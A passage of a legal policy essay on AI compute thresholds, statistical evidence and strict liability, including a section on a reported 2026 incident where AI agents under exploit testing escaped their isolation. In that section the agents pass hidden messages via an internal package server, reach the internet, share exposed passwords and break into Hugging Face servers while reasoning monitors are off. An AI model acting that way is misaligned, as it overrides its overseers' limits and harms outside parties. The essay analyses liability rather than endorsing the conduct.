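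Ord notes that many techniques hit a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, though developers were quickly raising that plateau, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains from extra inference are largest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Whoever runs the model also has to pay for the extra computation, so a small terrorist group would probably benefit less than a government.

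Lawmakers could count inference compute toward the threshold, but then a model's legal status would depend on how people use it after release. To avoid this, Ord suggests a lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference, though he concedes that this would complicate the rule.

### From general to dangerous capability

The main support for the second inference is that the same abilities can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. Knowledge of chemistry that helps a student pass an exam can also help someone make a poison, and skill at finding software bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so failures do more damage.

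The connection between training compute and risk is loose, however, because a developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data, and much of a model's compute may go into harmless abilities. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that multilingual models tend to need extra compute for each language, so a threshold may penalize developers for serving more people. Epoch AI's list of models that probably exceed 10^25 FLOP includes the video generators Sora and Veo 3, which could be very useful for fraud but of little use for making nerve gas.

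Narrow training data can also make a small model dangerous. A model trained mostly on protein or DNA sequences might help design a pathogen even if its training used a tiny fraction of a chatbot's compute. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold by a factor of six but did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models. She also notes that a developer could keep biological data below half of the total and face only the much higher general threshold. The laws now in force have no biological threshold and cover only general-purpose models, so they do not apply to a dangerous specialized model, whatever its size.

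### From dangerous capability to harm

A model that could help make a weapon harms nobody while it sits on a secure server. The risk to others depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society can respond. Hooker gives the example of two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. Their FLOP counts put them in the same legal category even though one is much safer. This is the most troubling gap in the chain for the charge of unfairness, because safeguards are largely under a careful developer's control.

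Safeguards offer less protection when a model is open-weight, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove them by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Jess Miers, a law professor, argued against California's SB 1047 in Techdirt's *SB 1047*, saying that larger models make fewer errors and could therefore reduce harm to society. Heim and Koessler accept that some risks of failure fall as models become more accurate and harder to manipulate, but say nobody has the data to tell whether this outweighs the added danger. Miers's argument is stronger for a model that gives medical advice than for one advising a poisoner, where greater accuracy makes matters worse. The threshold laws mostly address the second kind of case.

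### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on the principle that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and less final the requirements based on it should be. They proposed using compute as an "initial filter". Developers above the threshold would notify the government, evaluate their models and assess the risks, and the results would determine which further safety measures they had to take. Compute could also trigger some early precautions, as long as developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

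For that limited job, compute has practical advantages over better proxies. It is known early and easy to calculate, and cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Cutting compute to evade a threshold usually makes the model worse, and because compute costs money, a high threshold spares most small firms. Even the industry submission to the Commission, which preferred direct tests of capability, accepted compute as the most appropriate quantitative measure for now. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise supports using compute to decide which models need scrutiny, but not to make high-stakes decisions directly.

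In the same year, Hooker called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers had predicted poorly which abilities would emerge at which scale. She preferred a threshold that moves with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures. Heim and Koessler thought she had paid too little attention to the limited function a threshold can serve.

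Part of Hooker's evidence was that small models were beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. This is less damaging to compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest, because the gap in compute was much smaller. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the six-operations rule Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Both models were far below 10^25 operations. The data from Mertens and colleagues bear out Hooker's broader claim that efficiency varies enormously, but they also show that compute is the dominant factor at the frontier, where a filter for the most capable models has to work.

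Hooker also objected that no deployed model had reached the American threshold, which is no longer true. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first known model to pass 10^26, in February 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had listed 33 public models at or above 10^25, plus 22 more that it could not rule out. Only two had numerical estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Many developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch AI estimated it for some models from their benchmark scores, with an average error of about a factor of two. Those estimates aren't independent evidence that compute predicts performance.

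The number of models above these compute thresholds should rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Its median forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP is 165 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects between 61 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030, depending mainly on investment.

This growth is a particular problem for the EU's presumption. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have "high-impact capabilities", not that they are dangerous, so it needs only the first and best-supported inference, from compute to capability. But the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. GPT-4, one of the most advanced in 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The largest known training run is now about 50 times the threshold,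 so a new model that barely crosses it is much less likely to match the most advanced models.

### A worked example

Nobody knows what share of the models above either threshold is dangerous. The following figures are invented, and for simplicity, each model is either dangerous or not.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Below the line | 4 | 396 | 400 |
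| Total | 14 | 426 | 440 |

Of the 40 covered models, 10 (25%) are dangerous, and the other 30 are the rule's over-inclusion. Its under-inclusion is the 4 of 14 dangerous models, about 29%, that it fails to cover. The compute threshold works rather well as a filter, since a model above it is 25 times as likely to be dangerous as a model below it. But a regulator who declared a randomly chosen covered model dangerous would be wrong 75% of the time.

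Moving the compute threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If a higher threshold covered only 12 models, half of them dangerous, it would exclude 8 of the 14 dangerous models.

Whether 25% is high enough depends on what the law does with it. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *D* the expected harm if a dangerous model goes untested, *e* the share of that harm that testing prevents, and *C* the cost of a test. A duty to test is worth its cost when

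*p* × *e* × *D* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*e* × *D*).

Suppose a test costs $6 million and prevents half of an expected harm of $1 billion. The break-even probability is then 1.2%. Above the line, where the probability is 25%, each test prevents an average of $125 million in harm (0.25 × 0.5 × $1 billion), about 20 times its cost. Below the line, where the probability is 1%, each test prevents an average of $5 million, slightly less than its cost.

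Blocking a model's release is different, because the mistake costs more. If *B* is the loss from blocking a harmless model, blocking on size alone is better than doing nothing only when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*).

With *B* at $400 million, the break-even probability is about 29%, so 25% is below it. If the two mistakes cost the same, the break-even probability would be 50%, which corresponds to the usual standard of proof in civil lawsuits, "more likely than not".

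But the formula favors blocking even the 30 harmless models if the expected harm is large enough. If it were $10 billion, the break-even probability for blocking would fall below 4%, and blocking all 40 models would be better than releasing them untested. Anyone who thinks this would wrong the 30 developers needs a reason that doesn't depend on total cost. Legal philosophers have looked for such a reason in a long debate about when courts may judge an individual by statistics.

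### Judging a developer by statistics

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the best-known puzzle about statistical evidence, the Paradox of the Gatecrasher, in 1977. In the version in Pundik's *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* (2008), organizers sell 100 tickets to a football match and count 1,000 spectators. They sue one spectator for gatecrashing, with only those two numbers as evidence. The chance that he gatecrashed is 90%, far above the civil standard of proof, but holding him liable seems wrong, even though direct evidence with the same risk of error would seem sufficient. A critic of compute thresholds could say that the law treats a developer like this spectator, but with a much lower probability that the inference is correct.

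Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that people want evidence with the right causal connection to the harm, which such cases lack. In her example, a weaving taxi causes an accident that injures Mrs. Smith, who cannot see its color. Red Cab ran 60% of the cabs in town that night, so the probability that one of them caused the accident is 0.6, but nothing about the accident itself links it to Red Cab. A witness who saw a red cab would supply the connection, because the cab's color would explain what the witness saw. So would the discovery that Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, because the party would help explain the accident.

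Compute is more like the party than like Red Cab's share of the taxis, because it is a fact about the developer's own training run and helps cause whatever capabilities the model has. By Thomson's test it therefore seems to count as individualized evidence of capability, and the comparison with the gatecrasher is weaker than it first appears. But Thomson also thought that people who impose liability should have something close to a guarantee that they are right, so that they aren't right just by luck. The amount of compute used to train a model provides no such guarantee that the model is dangerous.

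*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains the puzzle differently. It calls a belief sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. A verdict based on a reliable eyewitness is sensitive, because the witness would probably have testified differently if another company's bus had caused the harm. A verdict based on market share is not, because the shares would have been the same either way. A finding of danger based on a good evaluation of the model would be sensitive, but one based on compute is not. If the developer had made the model harmless by adding safeguards, the operation count would be no lower and the finding would not change.

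Enoch and colleagues think courts should value sensitive beliefs because of incentives, not for their own sake. A parent choosing a criminal justice system for their children, they argue, should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its evidence is philosophically inferior. But if a court will hold every spectator liable regardless of what he did, the threat of liability gives nobody a reason to buy a ticket. Similarly, a developer can escape a size-based duty only by making its model smaller, not by making it safer. The problem is much less serious if the duty is to test the model and any further restrictions depend on the results, because a developer then benefits from making its model safe.

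Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defended generalization more broadly in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that all rules generalize, and that evidence that looks individual does too, since trusting an eyewitness means relying on how often such witnesses are right. A rule requiring airline pilots to retire at sixty excludes many who could still fly safely, but individual tests also produce errors. On this view, a threshold needs a sound statistical basis and tolerable errors, but it isn't objectionable just because it generalizes.

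Schauer later asked, in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021), what the statistics in these puzzles are supposed to be evidence of, since real legal proceedings don't start with a defendant and then look for something he did. The same question is useful for compute, which is fairly good evidence that a model is capable, weaker evidence that it is dangerous, and no evidence that the developer was careless.

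Courts accept some statistical evidence even when they assign liability. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that this is common in lawsuits over exposure to harmful substances. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that refusing such evidence can seriously wrong the victims when any of several companies might have caused an injury and nobody can show which one did. Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, also offers counterexamples to both the causal and the sensitivity accounts of why statistical evidence might be inadequate. Critics of compute thresholds therefore can't take for granted a general right not to be judged by statistics.

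Most of the debate also concerns findings about past conduct, and a duty to test involves no such finding. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can justify actions, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, even when the statistics cannot provide knowledge. A regulator who orders an evaluation, or who inspects a chemical plant because of the quantity of chemicals it stores, is in a similar position to the deli's customer.

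The objection can, however, apply to decisions about the future. Enoch and colleagues include predictions of dangerousness among the cases that raise the puzzle. Locking up a man because 25% of people with his profile commit violent crimes would be unjust, even though nobody would be making a finding about his past. Ordering him to take a test is easier to justify mainly because he loses much less if the prediction is wrong.

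Thomson made a similar point about claiming to know something. The more a listener would lose by relying on a false claim, compared with what he would lose by ignoring a true one, the surer the speaker has to be. By that reasoning, compute alone can justify making a developer run an evaluation if the possible harm is large enough, but keeping the developer's main product off the market requires evidence about the model itself.

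## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and large training runs

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it does to its neighbors, even if it took every reasonable precaution. American tort law imposes this strict liability because it classes blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that is uncommon and stays highly risky even when done with reasonable care. Several law professors want courts or legislatures to treat developing powerful AI models the same way. The law has long burdened companies for engaging in certain activities, however carefully they do so, and if these professors are right, a compute threshold might look like one more example.

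### From a flooded mine to a legal test

The doctrine comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. In 1860, contractors working for John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, built a reservoir above some disused mine shafts. When they filled it, the water broke through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher worked nearby. The contractors had been careless, but Rylands had not. The Court of Exchequer Chamber held him liable anyway in 1866, and the House of Lords agreed two years later. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that a person who collects on his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

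Most American courts adopted some version of this rule. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes their decisions in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
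2. a likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. its inappropriateness to the place where it happens;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

An activity need not satisfy all six factors on the older list, because a court can let a strong factor make up for a weak one. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, has two requirements, and a plaintiff must prove both. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

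*Spano v. Perini* (1969) shows how the doctrine works for blasting. Contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite in Brooklyn and wrecked a garage 125 feet away. Nobody proved that they had been careless. Under an older New York rule, blasters paid without fault for damage from flying debris but not from vibration. The state's highest court abandoned that distinction. It explained that the dispute was over "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage", not whether the blasting was lawful or proper. Even a blaster who measures his charges and clears the street cannot be sure how the ground will carry the shock.

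Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles from a mink ranch frightened the mother minks, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to hold the blaster strictly liable, because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying rock and shock waves, not because it frightens animals. By the same reasoning, a court that found frontier AI abnormally dangerous because it could help someone build a weapon should not apply strict liability when a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody.

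*Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows a limit of the doctrine. A railroad tank car holding 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a yard just south of Chicago. The switching railroad paid nearly $1 million for the cleanup and sued the shipper, American Cyanamid. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected strict liability because the leak resulted from a failure to maintain or inspect the car properly, which negligence law could address. Acrylonitrile also ranked only 53rd on a list of hazardous materials that railroads carried in large volumes, so a ruling against American Cyanamid would have implied strict liability for shippers of at least the 52 materials above it.

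Posner added that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. The court had to decide whether shipping acrylonitrile by rail through a populated area was abnormally dangerous, and the chemical's toxicity could not settle that question. For AI, this means a court would have to consider what a developer does with a model as well as how powerful the model is.

### Whether size matters in itself

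Courts have sometimes treated quantity as decisive. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer broke loose from a truck in Washington State and spilled gasoline onto a road below, where a 17-year-old driver died in the fire. The state's supreme court applied strict liability. Gasoline in a car's tank is an ordinary hazard, but the court thought gasoline carried as freight poses extraordinary dangers "deriving from sheer quantity, bulk and weight".

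The House of Lords gave less weight to quantity in *Transco v Stockport* (2003). Water leaking from a pipe that supplied a block of 66 flats had washed away an embankment supporting a gas main. The pipe carried much more water than a single household needs, but the judges thought that piping water to homes was routine and created no special hazard, so the rule in *Rylands* did not apply.

Volume mattered in *Siegler* because every extra gallon of gasoline in the trailer could burn. Training compute has no such direct connection to harm. When the run ends, the computation is over and only a file of parameters remains. That file would be just as dangerous if a more efficient developer had produced it with a tenth of the compute. Compute can therefore matter to this doctrine only as evidence of how dangerous the model is.

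The number of operations used in a training run is better evidence for some of the factors in section 520 than for others. A very large run makes it more likely that the model is capable, and so that any harm would be great, which is the second factor. But the third factor, risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate, depends on how well safeguards work, which the operation count doesn't measure. A developer that can pay for a very large run can usually also pay for better security.

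Size has one plausible connection to the third factor. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that holds generally, larger runs tend to produce models with more risk remaining after the developer has taken care. The inference still depends on capability, which size predicts only loosely, and a court deciding a single case would have much better evidence than the size of the run.

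### The case for covering AI

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explained that an AI company and its customer can agree on a price while exposing other people to risks that neither of them pays for. If the company had to pay for any resulting harm, it would have a reason to take those risks into account. Weil thinks the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which precautions make a model safe. In his view, even the leading companies don't know that yet, but they are in the best position to find out.

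Weil would apply strict liability only to companies that had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity. Where one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, he would have the court ask which of them had done so and judge the others by ordinary negligence principles. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies, as a question of law, so a jury could not decide after a disaster that training had been abnormally dangerous.

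In a 2024 Temple Law Review article, Renee Henson also defended strict liability for catastrophic harms caused by AI, including those caused by foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

Porcaro (2026) makes the most direct comparison with blasting in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, which uses the older name for the same doctrine. Dynamite is necessary for tunnels and mines, but some debris may always end up in the wrong place. Similarly, Porcaro argues, developers say their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems, and any guardrails will be imperfect because the models are complex, unpredictable and open to almost any input. He would hold whoever hosts a model and whoever uses it jointly liable. Judges and juries would then not have to determine what reasonable care requires from cutting-edge research.

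Porcaro's premise is that advanced AI creates "some degree of risk" that developers cannot fully mitigate. That is probably true, but it is also true of driving, surgery and most software, which the law governs mainly through negligence. Under the Restatement (Third), strict liability requires that the risk remaining after reasonable care be highly significant. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally concerned physical injury and property damage, while a hacked company typically loses data or money. His argument is strongest where a cyberattack has physical effects, such as shutting down a hospital or a power station.

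### Training, internal use and release

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan doubts that the doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits AI. He defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability and analyzes training, internal use and release separately. The elements of the doctrine apply differently to each of these activities.

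| Element | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of serious physical harm | Low while the model only learns from stored text; higher once it practices tasks on connected machines | Possibly high, because the newest models may run with fewer safeguards | Possibly high, but often through someone else's misuse |
| Risk left after reasonable care | Probably small if the developer isolates its machines and protects the model from theft | Uncertain, and the strongest argument for strict liability | Uncertain, because safeguards can fail and users may be careless or malicious |
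| Common usage | No, at frontier scale | No, for unreleased frontier models | Arguably yes, for widely used products |
| Who controls the model | Developer | Developer | Developer if it hosts the model; otherwise whoever has a copy |

Compute measures training, which for much of a run is the least dangerous of the three acts. While a model is learning to predict stored text, it cannot affect the outside world, and the main risk is theft. Later, however, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. These tasks may involve running code on real machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such runs in May and June 2026, during which AI agents (models carrying out tasks on their own) found ways around restrictions on communicating with each other and using the internet. A compute threshold counts operations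 from both stages equally.

Internal use most closely resembles *Rylands*, because the developer keeps something powerful on its own premises for its own purposes, and that thing may escape. Ramakrishnan explains that companies use their most capable models internally mainly to speed up AI research, and treats this as a source of serious risk that liability rules need to address. The usual reasons for sparing sellers do not apply, since the developer has not sold anything. A plaintiff would still have to show that a highly significant risk of physical harm remains even with careful isolation and monitoring.

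Ramakrishnan's doctrinal objections are strongest when applied to the release of a model, which is the act most people have in mind when they talk about dangerous AI. Courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on people who sell dangerous items rather than use them. He cites an Oregon case about a gun maker, where the court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself", and a comment in the Restatement (Third) that makes the same point about gun sales. The newer test also counts only the risk that remains when *all* the actors take reasonable care, and a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is plainly not doing so.

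This objection is stronger for some releases than for others. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe courts as sparing manufacturers once an object has left their control and possession. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers keeps both. It runs every query and can cut off a customer who asks for help with nerve gas, whereas a gun maker has no such control after a sale. A developer that publishes a model's parameters is much more like the gun maker.

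Ramakrishnan's second objection is that common usage defeats the claim. Common usage is one of six factors under the Restatement (Second), but under the Restatement (Third) it rules out strict liability altogether. He expects more developers, including foreign ones, to learn to build models with dangerous capabilities, which he thinks will make it increasingly hard to call the activity abnormally dangerous.

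The common-usage objection may already succeed for released models. The Restatement's comments treat supplying electricity as common even if a single company provides it, because wires reach most people's homes. Few companies build frontier chatbots, but many people use them, so a court could easily treat them the same way. For training, the objection is weaker than Ramakrishnan suggests. Even if dozens of companies trained models above 10^26 operations, the activity would still be much rarer than blasting, which courts have long treated as uncommon. An unreleased model that only a company's researchers can use isn't in common usage either.

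His third objection concerns a narrower rule, which he associates with Weil and Henson, that would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. He asks how a court would classify three capabilities: carrying out an extended attack on critical infrastructure without help, finding vulnerabilities in sophisticated code, and finding vulnerabilities in simple code. These differ only in degree. The first is expected to cause the most harm and the third the least, so releasing each calls for a different level of caution and justification. But courts weigh risk against justification in negligence cases. On this view, a court applying strict liability would return to the negligence inquiry when it decided which capabilities were abnormally dangerous.

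A defender could reply that courts have to draw such a line only once for each type of activity. They judged the risk of blasting once, for example, and don't judge it again for every explosion. The reply is persuasive for blasting because everyone can recognize an explosion. But AI capabilities vary continuously and change every few months, so courts would keep having to decide whether the latest model had crossed the line. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who think frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, also warn that courts are generally quite hesitant to add activities to that category.

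Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a legislature can ignore these doctrinal obstacles, but he thinks strict liability would still discourage developers from offering capabilities that benefit society as a whole. A legislature could also set a numerical threshold for strict liability.

### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill classifies the "development, training, and release" of a frontier AI model by a frontier developer as an abnormally dangerous activity and makes the developer liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault.

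A plaintiff would have to prove three things. First, the defendant conducted or directed a training run above 10^26 operations, a figure that the draft bill leaves in brackets for each state to settle. Second, the defendant develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, defined as one that works across at least two domains, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm. Third, catastrophic harm occurred. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

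The following invented cases show how the conditions combine. Each involves a general-purpose model that could cause a catastrophe, and the deaths listed are the only harm.

| Developer's largest run | What happened | Strictly liable under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | The model harmed nobody | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | The model caused 99 deaths | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | The model caused 100 deaths | No |
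| 2 × 10^26 | The model caused 100 deaths | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | A different model from the same developer, trained with 10^24, caused 100 deaths | Yes |

A large amount of compute is therefore necessary for liability but far from sufficient. The ARCH Act would use its figures for compute, deaths and property damage to hold developers liable without proof of negligence. Illinois's failed SB 3444 used nearly the same figures to shield developers from negligence suits.

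The last case in the table arises because the bill includes the compute figure in its definition of a developer but not in its definition of a model. A company that has once carried out a very large run is therefore strictly liable for its smaller models too. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's own summary, however, describes the bill as covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the drafters intended the bill's wording, the compute figure identifies large companies, and the size of the model that caused the damage is irrelevant.

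The capability condition is less restrictive than it seems, because by the time anyone sues, the model has already caused a catastrophe, which is strong evidence that it was capable of causing one. The condition mostly excludes single-purpose systems. Judging capability after the harm avoids Ramakrishnan's problem of classifying capabilities in advance, but the compute threshold is still arbitrary. Two developers whose models did identical damage would face different rules if one had used 9 × 10^25 operations in training and the other 2 × 10^26.

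The harm condition is also broader than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Deaths can accumulate over twelve months across all of a developer's models. Scattered medical errors by a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might bring the total to 100 without any single event that the public would call a disaster. Under the reasoning in the mink case, common-law strict liability probably wouldn't cover those deaths, since bad medical advice isn't the kind of harm that led people to compare frontier AI to dynamite.

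The institute's summary gives several arguments for the bill without separating them. One is that frontier development carries a high risk even with safeguards in place, which is the proper ground for strict liability. Another is that nobody can trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. That may be true, but it is an accusation of negligence, and the usual remedy for negligence is to enforce the duty of care. A third is that victims cannot prove what went wrong because the developer holds the evidence. This is a serious problem, but a court could also solve it by making the developer produce the evidence.

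Most of the bill attributes little culpability to developers. It would require them to pay compensation, as *Spano* required of blasters, and only after a disaster. But the state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill makes no exception for developers that took every precaution. These penalties go beyond compensating victims, and an unlimited penalty for a blameless company looks much more like punishment than anything in the enacted threshold laws.

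### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro called the incident a "perfect example" of why AI should count as ultrahazardous, but whether it is one depends on why the incident happened.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. None of its models had solved 198 of these tasks before. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages on an internal server for software packages and used the same server to get online. Some then looked for answers to the tasks on other companies' systems. On July 10, one agent found publicly exposed Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained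 a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible had never been released and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own account includes considerable evidence of negligence. The company had not applied the protections that its public products use. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce one model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. It also had not turned on the software that monitors models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand what that meant.

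A company might reasonably switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do at its worst. That explains why OpenAI didn't use protections that discourage hacking, but not the lack of monitoring, because a company can monitor a model's reasoning without weakening the model. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work, so extending them to these tests should not have been prohibitively expensive. The finding that monitoring would have worked calls for some caution, since OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation.

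Other evidence suggests that reasonable care could not have eliminated the risk. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by chaining together flaws that nobody had known about and so nobody could have patched. But the test was meant to show whether the models could find and exploit software flaws, so a careful company would have expected them to find new ones and planned for an escape.

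The breach therefore looks more like the leaking tank car than like blasting. Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a very similar case in 2024, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment. They called this "careless development" and thought it plausible that existing negligence law would make the developer liable.

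California takes a similar view of the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. An earlier suit by a legal nonprofit accuses OpenAI of failing to control agents it knew were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit.

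The nonprofit also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes it, the law bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The ARCH Act has a similar provision. The plaintiff still has to prove everything the claim requires, so removing this defense does not impose strict liability.

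The best argument for treating the breach as more than carelessness comes from OpenAI's own spokesperson, who told the Associated Press that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If careful labs have the same trouble, OpenAI seems less negligent, but the activity itself seems dangerous even when done carefully, as blasting is. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies, takes that view, alleging that the companies know of no reliable method to control their systems. It asks the court to intervene before a catastrophe.

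A single breach with the monitors off cannot show how much risk remains when safeguards are running. Even a hundredfold reduction might leave a substantial risk if a developer runs enough tests. Suppose that one run in 1,000 would attack an outside system without safeguards, and one in 100,000 with them. A company that carried out a million runs a year would still expect ten attacks, not counting any that its monitors stopped. These figures are invented, and a court would need the real ones. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It would be useful to know how many of those incidents happened with every standard safeguard running.

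Strict liability might not have helped Hugging Face, because the doctrine concerns physical harm and the reported losses were data and credentials. The ARCH Act would not have applied either, unless a court was willing to call the incident a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Ramakrishnan proposes a change to negligence law that fits the breach better. When a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The malfunction itself would satisfy the burden of production, the duty to bring some evidence on a point before a court will consider it. A judge could go further and shift the burden of persuasion, so that the developer would lose unless it convinced the jury it had not been negligent. Either rule would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside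 a laboratory, while leaving a careful developer with a defense. Both would depend on what the model did, not on the size of its training run.

### Liability after harm and duties before it

Strict liability and threshold duties rest on nearly opposite assumptions about care. Courts impose strict liability because reasonable care cannot remove the risk, so someone has to pay for the accidents that remain. A legislature that makes developers above a threshold evaluate and monitor their models presumably thinks care will help. The law on blasting therefore gives threshold duties little direct support. Ramakrishnan's objections do not count against these duties either, since a state can require a company to test a product whether or not making it is abnormally dangerous.

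Strict liability and threshold duties also burden different developers, because strict liability applies only after harm occurs and a threshold duty applies before. Suppose again that 30 of the 40 models above a threshold are harmless and that a required test costs $6 million per model. The developers of the harmless models would spend $180 million on tests, but they would owe nothing under strict liability because their models would never hurt anyone. A critic who mainly objects that thresholds burden developers of harmless models therefore has some reason to prefer strict liability. A critic more concerned about careful developers should prefer the test, because its cost is known, while strict liability could bankrupt a company for an accident it did everything reasonable to prevent.

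In practice, developers pay some of the cost of strict liability before any harm occurs, because they buy insurance. An insurer that couldn't tell the ten dangerous models from the thirty harmless ones would have to charge all forty developers, and might well set its prices partly by size. The harmless developers would then still be paying because of a statistical inference, but to an insurer instead of a testing laboratory.

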